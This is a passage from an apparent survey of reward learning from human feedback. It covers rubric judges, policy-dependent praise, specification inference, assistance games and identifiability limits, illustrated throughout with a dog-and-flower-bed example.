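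Fixed rubrics, like old comparisons, can become outdated as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers, and reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends learned rubrics to image generation. By default, it proposes five candidate rubrics per comparison and keeps those that support the original choice.

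### One rule, several readings

People can inspect a written rule, edit it and give it to another model. But a rule such as "be concise" doesn't settle whether a given answer satisfies it, so the reward depends on how a judge interprets the rule.

Even one judge can be inconsistent. Wang and Xiong had their judge repeat the same yes-or-no decisions 100 times with random sampling. On average, the more common answer came up about 83% of the time, so about one check in six went against the judge's usual answer. They consider this highly consistent, but the lowest possible figure is 50%.

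Switching judges makes a larger difference. Findeis and colleagues took the best constitution that GPT-4o had produced for the reversed labels and gave it to Claude 3 Opus. With this constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 70.0% of the labels and Claude agreed with 58.9%. Claude agreed with only 24.2% without it, so much of the constitution's meaning carried over, but not all of it.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, studied a much longer document, OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI models complied with it. Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers as violations or unclear, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Each pair of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the answers.

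Some of that agreement is due to chance, since judges who flagged 40% of answers at random would agree 52% of the time. The actual average of about 72% is only 0.42 of the way from 52% to perfect agreement. The researchers report this fraction as Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance.

One user asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the OpenAI model wrote one. The judge o3 accepted the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude rejected it as inaccurate because it left out well-established theories. o3 was the stricter judge in a case about how banks assess loans, where Claude accepted an educational example and o3 rejected it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice.

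The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to differences in interpretation. They designed the requests to set two values against each other, so agreement is presumably higher on everyday requests. Newer models may also agree more often, but a better judge cannot settle a question the document leaves open.

Some rules also conflict. If a request could be either dangerous or legitimate research, helping may break a safety rule, while refusing may break the instruction to assume good intentions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the choice between principles is then left to annotators and training algorithms. Software can often check whether any behaviour satisfies all the rules when they are written as logical formulas, but there is no such test for rules written in English.

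### Is the rule the reason?

A rule can predict people's choices without being the reason they made them. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a preference does not reveal which criteria an answer met, even though the criteria determine the preference. If the preferred answer is both more accurate and longer, "select the more accurate answer" and "select the longer answer" fit the choice equally well.

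Preference data can also leave the weights of a rubric's criteria ambiguous. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for emotional-support conversations and rewards it when a rubric favours the preferred answer. If that answer is better by the same margin on warmth and on practical advice, every way of dividing the weight between them earns the same reward. The method therefore needs a second reward for ranking the priorities correctly.

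Findeis and colleagues saw this ambiguity in six runs on AlpacaEval. Three of the resulting constitutions included a rule favouring wordy or redundant answers, while one favoured concise answers. Across all 648 comparisons, a rule for choosing the "overly lengthy" answer picked the preferred answer only 52% of the time when it applied, so the data barely support either rule.

The wording of a rule can also suggest a motive that nobody had. One of the prompts tells the language model that the annotator was looking for bad answers. "Select the overly lengthy answer" and "select the more detailed answer" would often lead to the same choice, but only the first makes the annotator sound foolish. Findeis and colleagues do not claim that annotators followed the rules their method finds.

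The sustainability result is a clearer case. Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators disliked environmentalism, since about 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to what users had asked, so a rule to stay on topic explains the choices better than a rule to avoid sustainability, even though the latter predicts them.

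Some annotators in that dataset had written down their reasons, which the method did not use. A language model classified 60.4% of these explanations as matching at least one feature active in the comparison, compared with 33.3% for inactive features. The features are therefore related to the reasons people give, although people often misdescribe their own reasoning.

Filtering preference data can help test one possible explanation for a preference. LMArena users preferred sexual content, but they might only have disliked refusals. Movva and colleagues removed every comparison containing an explicit refusal, and the preference did not change.

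A similar test for sustainability would need new comparisons on topics where sustainability matters, such as how to cut packaging waste. If annotators prefer answers that discuss sustainability in these comparisons, a reward model that learned to penalise the subject would be wrong, even though it predicted their earlier choices correctly.

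## How specification inference and policy-dependent feedback fit together

Specification inference treats the objective as a set of acceptable trajectories, while policy-dependent feedback concerns how the trainer produces her signals, which she bases partly on what the learner already does. A trainer can have a specification in mind and still praise progress towards it, so a learner may need both ideas.

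### The joint observation model

Suppose the trainer has sent signals h₁ to hₙ, and πₜ was the learner's policy when she sent hₜ. If the signals are independent once the objective and the policies are known, Bayes' rule gives

P(objective | signals) ∝ P(objective) × Π P(hₜ | objective, πₜ).

In standard specification inference, the objective is a specification φ, each signal is a demonstration ξ, and each factor is P(ξ | φ), which does not depend on the learner's policy. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that the trainer satisfies φ at a fixed rate, whether she is showing the task to a robot that is just starting to learn it or to one that has nearly mastered it.

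In COACH, MacGlashan and colleagues model feedback as the advantage, which depends on both the objective and the current policy. COACH uses the feedback to make the praised action more likely, then discards it without inferring the objective.

The flower-bed grid shows what this loses. Suppose the learner knows that home is worth 1 but doesn't know the penalty c for entering the bed. The dog has always walked through the bed, for a return of 0.81 − c. This time it takes the left-hand route, for a return of 0.66, and the trainer says "good". If praise means a positive advantage, then 0.66 > 0.81 − c, so c must be more than about 0.15. COACH would use the praise only to make the dog more likely to go left. If the dog had already been going left every time, the advantage would be zero whatever the penalty, and the trainer's reaction would reveal nothing about c.

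Storing the policy alongside the signal also helps with a problem in Deep COACH, where old praise can reinforce an action that the trainer would now scold. Interpreted with the stored policy, the praise means that going left was better than crossing the bed, which is still true after the dog discovers the right-hand route. A learner that infers an objective can therefore keep using the old praise as evidence.

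An explicit objective also lets the learner plan a new route when a fence blocks its usual path. Feedback, in turn, gives a specification learner information about behaviour that the trainer would never demonstrate, including the learner's own mistakes.

The joint model is harder to apply than it looks, because the trainer reacts to what she believes the policy is. The learner has access to its own policy, but it has to estimate what she has concluded about it from the few walks she has seen.

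### "Good" for a safe detour

Suppose the trainer's specification is either "any safe path will do" or "only the shortest safe path will do", and the learner considers the two equally likely. The dog has been walking through the flower bed. Today it takes the safe detour on the left, and the trainer says "good". The probabilities below are calculated for this example, not measured in an experiment.

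If "good" is a label of acceptability and the trainer is right 90% of the time, she says it with probability 0.9 if any safe path will do and 0.1 if only the shortest will. The learner's belief in "any safe path will do" rises from 50% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%.

If "good" means "better than before", the detour deserves praise under both specifications, because the dog used to trample the flowers. She says "good" with probability 0.9 either way, so the belief stays at 50%.

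Suppose instead that the dog has always taken the detour and tries the right-hand path for the first time. If "good" only labels a path as acceptable, the learner can infer nothing from it, since this path is acceptable under both specifications. But if "good" is a comment on progress, its probability depends on the specification. If only the shortest path will do, the change is an improvement, and the trainer praises it with probability 0.9. If any safe path will do, the change makes no difference, and she might praise it half the time. Hearing "good" therefore lowers the learner's belief in "any safe path will do" to 0.5/1.4, or about 36%.

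| What the dog did before | What it does now | Belief in "any safe path" if "good" means "acceptable" | Belief in "any safe path" if "good" means "better than before" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the bed | Goes left | 90% | 50% |
| Went left | Goes right | 50% | 36% |

Misinterpreting the trainer's feedback can seriously mislead the learner. If she wants only the shortest path but praises the detour as progress, a learner that treats her praise as a label of acceptability becomes 90% sure of the wrong specification. The opposite mistake is less harmful, because a learner that thinks she is judging progress when she is labelling acceptability stays at 50% and only fails to learn from her answer.

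### Reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single formula for many kinds of human signal. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options C, which the person may never have listed or even thought about. A grounding function ψ translates each option into a trajectory that the robot could follow. The probability of choosing option c is then given by the Boltzmann model:

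P(c | r, C) = exp[β r(ψ(c))] / Σ exp[β r(ψ(c′))],

summing over all the options c′ in C. Here r is the reward for a whole trajectory. If an option corresponds to several possible trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

For example, a person who switches a robot off could have left it running. Her choice suggests that stopping was better than whatever the robot was about to do. Other signals need other options and groundings:

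| Signal | Options | Trajectory for each option | Does it involve the learner's own behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | The same trajectory | Only if the learner produced them |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have shown | The same trajectory | No |
| Instruction, such as "avoid the rug" | Every instruction she could have given | Any trajectory that obeys it | No |
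| Correction | Every push she could have given the robot | The robot's trajectory, bent to follow the push | Yes |
| Switching off | Off, or do nothing | Stop here, or carry on as planned | Yes |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person expected | Yes |

Policy dependence enters through the grounding. Jeon and colleagues cite MacGlashan's findings as their reason for grounding punishment in the trajectory that the person expected. With this choice, the log odds of praise are

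β × [r(what the learner did) − r(what she expected)].

If she expects the learner to follow its current policy, the second term averages to that policy's value, V. The bracketed expression is then the return minus V, which on average equals the advantage of the first action. The advantage model is therefore close to a special case of reward-rational choice.

With β = 5, the formula predicts that the trainer praises the left-hand detour 99% of the time if the dog used to cross the bed, 50% if it always went left, and 32% if it used to go right. Like the advantage model, the formula doesn't explain why participants in MacGlashan's experiment mostly scolded the steady dog. If "expected" means what the trainer demands rather than what she predicts, the formula, like regret, cannot explain the praise for the improving dog.

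A specification fits into the same formula. If the reward is a constant times φ(ξ), a choice among all trajectories gives the maximum entropy likelihood from specification inference, apart from the weights for chance events. For praise, the log odds become a constant times

φ(ξ) − p,

where p is the probability that the learner's usual behaviour satisfies φ. This formula combines an explicit specification with the learner's policy.

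But it also exposes a limit of plain yes-or-no specifications, which don't rank failures. If only the shortest safe path will do, the detour and the walk through the flower bed both score 0, so the formula treats the detour as no improvement and predicts praise half the time. If praise has a probability of 90% when any safe path will do, hearing "good" raises the belief in that specification from 50% to 64%. To treat the detour as progress, the learner also has to know which failures are worse, for instance that trampling the flowers is worse than taking too long.

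### Demonstrations for the learner's benefit

Reward-rational choice treats a demonstration as if the person would have behaved the same way with nobody watching, but real teachers change what they do when someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) compares doing a task with showing someone else how to do it. Someone teaching a novice to cook chicken, for example, might wash her hands with exaggerated care to make clear that raw meat is hazardous.

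Their model has three steps. A person who is just doing the task picks trajectory j with probability P_doing(j | R), using the Boltzmann model for each action. An observer who assumes this applies Bayes' rule:

P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R) P(R).

A person who is showing the task picks a trajectory according to what that observer would conclude:

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α.

The larger α is, the more strongly she favours the most informative trajectory.

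In the earlier Bayesian example, the learner wants to know whether the trainer minds the dog walking on the flower bed. It starts out 50% confident that she does. Seeing one walk along the right-hand path would raise that to 68%, one along the left-hand path would raise it to 78%, and one through the bed would lower it to about 1%. If she minds the bed and is just taking the dog home, she uses the right-hand path about six times as often as the left. If she is instead showing the learner what she wants, and chooses among these three walks with α = 1, she goes left 53% of the time, rising to 80% with α = 10. She favors the left-hand path when teaching, though it is less efficient, because it passes the bed more often.

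Ho and his co-authors tested the model on two groups of Mechanical Turk workers. In the first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a grid. For two of the goals, the model predicts that a teacher will approach from a side that rules out the other goals early. People showing the goal to a partner did this in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people just trying to reach it.

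The second experiment, with 58 people, used a grid where orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the player two points. People who were just doing the task went efficiently to the goal. The teachers, who were showing the task, wandered over different safe colours and sometimes stepped back and forth between them, revisiting an average of 1.38 tiles per round compared with 0.10 for the other group. Both groups won about the same number of points, despite the teachers' extra steps. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the true rewards better from the teachers' trajectories than from the other group's, even though it modelled the teachers as just doing the task.

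Here the demonstrator responds to what the learner is likely to believe, whereas in COACH the trainer praises the learner based on what it does. This dependence on the learner's beliefs can also mislead a specification learner. DISS, the search method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, treats a detour as a hint that the direct route is unacceptable. If a trainer walks the long way round to draw attention to the flower bed, DISS might infer that the right-hand path is forbidden too.

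### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the person's choice of how to teach is part of the problem that the robot has to solve. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where a_H and a_R are their actions. The human knows the parameter θ, which describes what she wants, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over it. Because they share the reward, she benefits from teaching and the robot benefits from learning, although neither goal appears in the formula.

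In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items of her choice. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so she likes paperclips slightly more. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot learns only that θ is at least 0.5. If it initially thought all values equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00. A robot that assumes she is maximising her immediate reward concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.04 at first but gains her 3.2 when the robot acts.

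Inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to a human who acts as though the robot weren't there. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting this way is generally not the human's best strategy. Developers should therefore expect people who know a robot is learning from them to depart from expert behaviour.

Assistance games include both parts of the joint model, since the objective is explicit and the human's actions can depend on everything the robot has done so far. The objective could be a specification, with θ identifying the formula, if the state also records the part of the past that the formula refers to. However, the game does not specify how real people give feedback. Solving the game shows how two players would behave if they could agree on their strategies before the human learns θ.

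Calculating this also takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the problem by proving that the robot can act optimally knowing only the current state and its own beliefs about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the complexity by a further exponential factor and drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In its solutions to larger problems, the human teaches and the robot interprets her behaviour as teaching, which earns her more reward.

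### Which mistake about the teacher costs less?

A robot may not know whether a person is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare a literal robot, which assumes that she is just doing the task, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that she is teaching a literal one. They prove that in any game with shared payoffs,

U(teaching, pedagogic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(doing, literal) ≥ U(doing, pedagogic),

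where U is the payoff for each pair of human and robot. The proof takes three steps:

1. The pedagogic robot is the best possible partner for a person who is teaching, so no other robot can do better with her.
2. A person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who ignores it. Otherwise she would not be teaching it successfully.
3. The literal robot is the best possible partner for a person who is just doing the task.

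Mistaking someone who is doing the task for a teacher is therefore at least as costly as making the opposite mistake.

Milli and Dragan then gave both robots the demonstrations from Ho's second experiment and had them infer which colours were safe. The literal robot was more accurate even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of these people better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real teachers must also differ from the pedagogic model in other ways.

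A more realistic model of people would not necessarily fix this. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict people's actions better and still be worse at inferring what they want. Inference depends on how much more likely an action is under one objective than under another, and a model can get this ratio wrong while assigning high probabilities to the actions people take. Likewise, adding the learner's policy to a model of praise may improve its predictions of feedback without making the inferred specification more accurate.

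The theorem does not show that ignoring the learner's policy is also the safer mistake, because its second step requires the teacher to help a literal learner. A trainer who praises the detour as progress does not meet this requirement, because she makes a learner that takes "good" to mean "acceptable" 90% sure of the wrong specification.

### Asking whether behaviour is acceptable

A learner can avoid guessing what praise means by asking a more precise question. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) combine demonstrations with the teacher's assessments of the robot's own attempts. They point out that demonstrations alone can produce a policy with too many restrictions. In the table-setting data, for instance, a learner concluded that the fork had to go down before the spoon. A robot could correct this error by putting the spoon down first and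 asking whether that was acceptable.

Shah and colleagues use Bayesian inference, and the robot chooses the way of performing the task whose acceptability it is least sure about. In simulation, the specifications it learned were at least as similar to the teacher's as those learned from demonstrations alone. The researchers also had people teach a real robot to set a dinner table.

Questions about whether one trajectory satisfies the specification are called membership queries. A preference query instead asks which of two trajectories is better. Their value depends on what the learner is trying to find out. In the flower-bed example, suppose the two specifications are equally likely and the trainer answers with 90% reliability. Researchers measure the value of an answer in bits, and one bit would settle the question completely:

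| Question | Expected information |
|---|---|
| Is the right-hand path acceptable? | 0 bits |
| Is the left-hand path acceptable? | 0.53 bits |
| Which of the two paths is better? | 0.15 bits |

The right-hand path is acceptable under both specifications, so asking about it wouldn't help the learner tell them apart. The preference query is less informative than the membership query about the left-hand path, because a trainer who accepts any safe path has to choose between the two at random. But the preference query has the advantage that the learner's past behaviour cancels out of the comparison. With the membership query, the learner relies on the trainer to judge the path itself rather than how much the dog has improved.

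Acceptability labels also suit DISS, which already searches for automata that agree with labelled examples but has to guess the labels. A trainer could supply some of them. But DISS requires each automaton to agree with every example in its current collection, so a single "good" that meant "better than before" could rule out the correct specification.

### Learning from several kinds of feedback

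If signals are independent once the reward is known, a learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They started with 1,371 possible sets of weights for these goals. A hand-written reward function that worked in two training scenes ruled out many of them, but some of the rest brought the arm too close to the person in new scenes. Adding one improved trajectory and one comparison left only sets of weights that produced the right trajectory in all four scenes.

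The robot can also choose which kind of feedback to ask for next by estimating how much each would reduce its uncertainty. In simulations on 25-by-25 grids, with simulated people who never made mistakes, demonstrations were best at the beginning, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Using both gave more accurate results than demonstrations alone and took fewer queries than comparisons alone.

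When the person chooses which signal to give, that choice may itself be informative. If she switches the robot off when she could have corrected it, she may think its plan is too flawed to correct. Jeon and colleagues call the choice of signal a meta-choice and model it with the same formula.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of how good certain situations are, and preferences between such descriptions. They trained reward models on 10,000 examples of each kind, then used those models to train agents in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. With error-free feedback, some kinds produced agents that did as well in three environments as an expert trained on the true reward. Descriptions and preferences between them generally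 worked best, although demonstrations did better for a swimming robot. In some environments, including the swimming robot, every kind fell well short of training with the true reward.

We can learn little about policy dependence from these experiments, because a program calculated the feedback from a known reward function. For ratings, it divided the possible returns into ten equal bands and gave a score from 1 to 10. As long as the bands stay fixed, a given return always gets the same rating. Metz and colleagues mention an option to update the bands as new behaviour comes in. A return that was rated 8 when the agent was weak might then be rated 4 once the agent is strong, much as a human trainer might raise her standards.

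Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, come closer to the joint model. In their task, a speaker knows how valuable different mushrooms are and sends one message to a listener, who then makes H choices. An instruction names a mushroom to pick, while a description gives the value of a feature, such as being green. The speaker evaluates a message by what the listener will do after hearing it:

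U = (1/H) U_present + (1 − 1/H) U_future.

U_present is the listener's expected reward from the current patch of mushrooms, and U_future is its expected reward from a patch that neither it nor the speaker has seen. In simulation, instructions worked better than descriptions when the listener had few choices to make, but worse when it had many.

The listener then works backwards from the message to the values of the features. The objective is explicit, and the message depends on the listener's policy. If the listener doesn't know how far ahead the speaker is looking, it can infer H and the values together. Sumers and colleagues say this reduces the risk of relying on a wrong model of the teacher, which Milli and Dragan identified. In an online experiment, their model predicted what people said, and the listener recovered the values. But each choice was a single step, so the task did not test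 whether the method works for long sequences of actions.

A learner could treat the meaning of "good" in the same way. Suppose the dog's trainer is equally likely to label acceptability or judge progress, and each specification is still equally likely. After she praises the first detour, the learner's belief in "any safe path will do" is 64%. The dog then repeats the detour and she says "bad". Repeating the detour shows no progress, so suppose that a trainer who judges progress would say "good" or "bad" with equal probability. The learner is now 83% sure that she judges progress, but its belief in "any safe path will do" is back at 50%. The dog has to try the right-hand path to find out more. If she praises that, the probability that only the shortest path will do rises to 61%.

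## What human signals cannot determine

The dog's trainer could settle whether any safe path will do by reacting to a few more walks, but other questions about what she wants would stay open even after a million walks. An objective is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. Most human signals leave at least some ambiguity even with unlimited data.

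*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) treats a source of data as a function f that turns the trainer's reward function R* into data, such as her policy or her choices between clips. With unlimited data, a learner can narrow the candidates to the reward functions R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*), but it can't tell which of them is R*. This ambiguity is harmless if every candidate gives the same result when used. A learner that only needs an optimal policy can therefore tolerate much more ambiguity than one that has to report what the trainer values.

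### Shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a certain kind of bonus never changes which policies are optimal. Pick any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state, and set

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole walk, the bonuses cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, because the potential of each later state is added when the dog arrives and subtracted when it leaves, with the same discount. The return of every policy from that starting state therefore shifts by the same amount. In tasks that end, this requires the potential of the final state to be zero.

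Suppose a dog can be in the garden or the house, and the trainer gives 1 whenever a step ends in the house. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0 for the garden and 20 for the house, the rewards become:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the garden | 0 | 0 |
| Go from garden to house | 1 | 19 |
| Stay in the house | 1 | −1 |
| Go from house to garden | 0 | −20 |

Going indoors and staying there is the best policy under either reward function, with a return of 10 from the garden, even though the shaped rewards look as if they came from someone who dislikes having the dog indoors. But if the learner starts to plan with γ = 0.99, staying indoors forever has a return of −100 under the shaped rewards and leaving has a return of −20, so a dog in the house walks out.

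A change in the environment can also mislead the learner, depending on how it stores the reward. The optimal advantage is the average of a shaped reward with Φ = V*, and, as in the earlier fence example, it still ranks going right highest after a fence has blocked that path. A learner that stored the shaped reward for each step, including the cell where the step ends, would do better. If the fence keeps the dog in place when it tries to go right, each attempt earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81, or about −0.08. Repeated attempts add up to a discounted total of −0.81, while going left loses 0.15 once, so the dog goes left.

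### What each kind of data leaves open

A trainer who always acts optimally reveals little about her reward function. In the flower-bed grid, she takes the right-hand path whether the penalty for entering the bed is 0.01 or 1,000. Skalse and colleagues prove that her policy is consistent with every reward function that makes the same actions optimal in every state.

A trainer who makes mistakes according to the Boltzmann model reveals more about the reward function. With β = 5, she goes right 1.6 times as often as she steps into the bed if the penalty is 0.1, and 148 times as often if it is 1. Her policy determines the reward function except for shaping and what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. The same is true under maximum causal entropy.

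| Unlimited data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Policy of a trainer who always acts optimally | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Policy of a Boltzmann trainer with known β | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories from the start | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for steps the learner can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |
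| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and which are zero |

The result for noisy comparisons of clips requires people to compare clips of different lengths, including a single step with an empty clip. Knox and colleagues found that if all the clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward at every step does not affect the comparisons.

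Error-free comparisons are less informative than noisy ones because they reveal only the order of the outcomes. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3 to one trainer and 0, 2 and 3 to another. An even chance of the best or the worst is worth 1.5 to both, so the first trainer should prefer this gamble to the middle outcome and the second should not. If neither ever errs, their comparisons of the three outcomes are identical, so the learner can't tell the trainers apart. Under the logistic choice model with β = 1, the first picks the best outcome over the middle one 88% of the time and the second does so 73% of the time. But the learner can infer the size of the gap in value from these percentages only if people's mistakes follow the model exactly.

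Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the learner only needs an optimal policy in the same environment, except when it learns from error-free comparisons. The ambiguity becomes serious when the environment changes. Suppose a bridge holds half the time. One reward function gives 1 for getting across and −1 for falling in, and another gives the reverse. Crossing averages zero under both, so the learner cannot tell them apart from the trainer's policy. If someone repairs the bridge so that it always holds, the learner should cross under the first reward function but not under the second.

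Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. If the data cannot rule out redistribution, the learned reward could take any value wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones. This result assumes that rewards can depend on the state in which a step ends. Making rewards depend only on the current state and action rules out redistribution, but shaping can then go wrong as it did in the fence example.

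### Wrong assumptions about the trainer

So far the learner has had the right observation model. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study what happens when that model is wrong. The learner assumes that a trainer with reward function R behaves according to f(R), but she actually behaves according to g(R). If her true reward function is R*, the learner infers some R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to this mistake if every such R′ is equivalent to R*, for example in the sense that both rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

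A wrong β does little harm. If a learner assumes β = 1 when the trainer's true value is 5, it infers rewards that are five times too large, but their ranking stays the same.

A wrong discount factor is more dangerous. Suppose the trainer uses 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.99. Any reward function that fits her behaviour still fits after the learner adds 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state. Under her discount factor, the added term is harmless shaping, 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s), plus an extra reward of 0.09Φ(s′) for entering s′. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so the extra reward can outweigh everything she cares about. The same can happen if the learner assumes 0.901, but Φ must be larger.

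This is a worst case, and a learner that prefers small rewards would avoid an enormous Φ. A learner that keeps planning with 0.99 in the same environment would also still choose the trainer's most frequent actions. Problems arise when somebody treats the learned rewards as a description of what the trainer wants, or uses them elsewhere.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats two reward functions as either equivalent or not. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how far apart they are. They replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution, rescale it to length 1, and take half the distance between the two rescaled functions. The resulting value runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only if the original reward functions rank policies the same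 way. They conclude that very mild errors in the model of the trainer can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function.

People depart from the standard models in known ways. For instance, inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes exponential discounting, but much behavioural research supports hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay of t days might divide a reward's value by 1 + t. Someone who discounts this way prefers 10 today to 15 tomorrow, because 15/2 is 7.5. If both rewards are delayed by another 30 days, she prefers the 15, because 15/32 is more than 10/31. No single exponential discount factor fits both choices, so a learner that assumes exponential discounting has to treat one as an error.

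*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports more encouraging evidence from experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of the person can cause large errors, but that the errors can shrink as the models improve. The theorems cover every reward function that fits the data, including ones a practical algorithm would be unlikely to choose.

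### Separating wants from planning

Better models of people would have to come from somewhere, and behaviour alone cannot supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue as follows:

1. A person's policy π comes from a reward function R and a planner p, which turns reward functions into policies, so p(R) = π. The planner contains all her biases and mistakes.
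2. The learner knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that have not arisen, but nothing else about her.
3. For any reward function and any policy, some planner connects the two. A planner could, for instance, ignore the reward function and always produce π. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.
4. The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Here the simplicity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function.
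5. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.
6. Every explanation has an opposite of about the same length, in which the person wants the reverse and plans to get as little of it as possible.
7. A sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones.

The trainer who leads her dog along the right-hand path illustrates the problem. These explanations all predict the same walks:

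| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| The dog home and the flowers intact | Well |
| Nothing | She takes this path whatever she wants |
| Each of these steps for its own sake | One step at a time |
| The flowers trampled and the dog kept out | As badly as possible |

The fifth premise holds because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. The explanation "She wants nothing and always does this" adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so it is close to the minimum length.

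Armstrong and Mindermann offer evidence for the seventh premise but leave it as a conjecture. A sensible explanation has to record how strong each bias is in each situation. In one study, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so a sensible explanation contains choices that are not in the policy. The argument holds without this premise, because the sixth still leaves the learner unable to choose between what the trainer wants and its exact opposite.

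Observing a trainer in more environments does not necessarily help identify the reward function, since a trainer who plans as badly as possible could do so in every environment. The learner's regret could be high. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy, some reward function makes the regret at least half of the largest possible.

### Replies to the impossibility result

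We usually have some idea of how rational a person is before we observe her. Suppose a learner assigns 99% probability to the trainer favouring actions that are good by her own reward function (β = 5) and 1% to her favouring bad ones (β = −5). It also considers any reward function and its negative equally plausible beforehand. Each demonstration is as likely if she wants R and favours good actions as if she wants −R and favours bad ones, so the odds between these two explanations stay at 99 to 1 however many demonstrations the learner sees. The learner can act sensibly, but its confidence that she wants R rather than −R comes from its initial assumption about her rationality, not from the demonstrations.

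Armstrong and Mindermann accept this reply. They call such assumptions normative and hope that a few weak ones will be enough. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The specification method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also relies on a normative assumption, since it rules out any formula that the trainer satisfies less often than random actions would.

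The details of a person's irrationality are harder to learn from data. Evans and colleagues inferred specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with preferences. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner and the reward function in separate steps. Skalse and Abate report that they found significant practical difficulties.

Another reply is to combine several kinds of evidence. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone, provided neither source already settles everything the other does, but they note that most sources have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows how each source depends on the reward function. Without that knowledge, the learner can't tell from the words alone whether a trainer who says "I want the dog home" means it, or wants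 the opposite and plans as badly as possible. Assuming that people usually describe their goals honestly would favor the first interpretation, and her words could then help the learner interpret her demonstrations.

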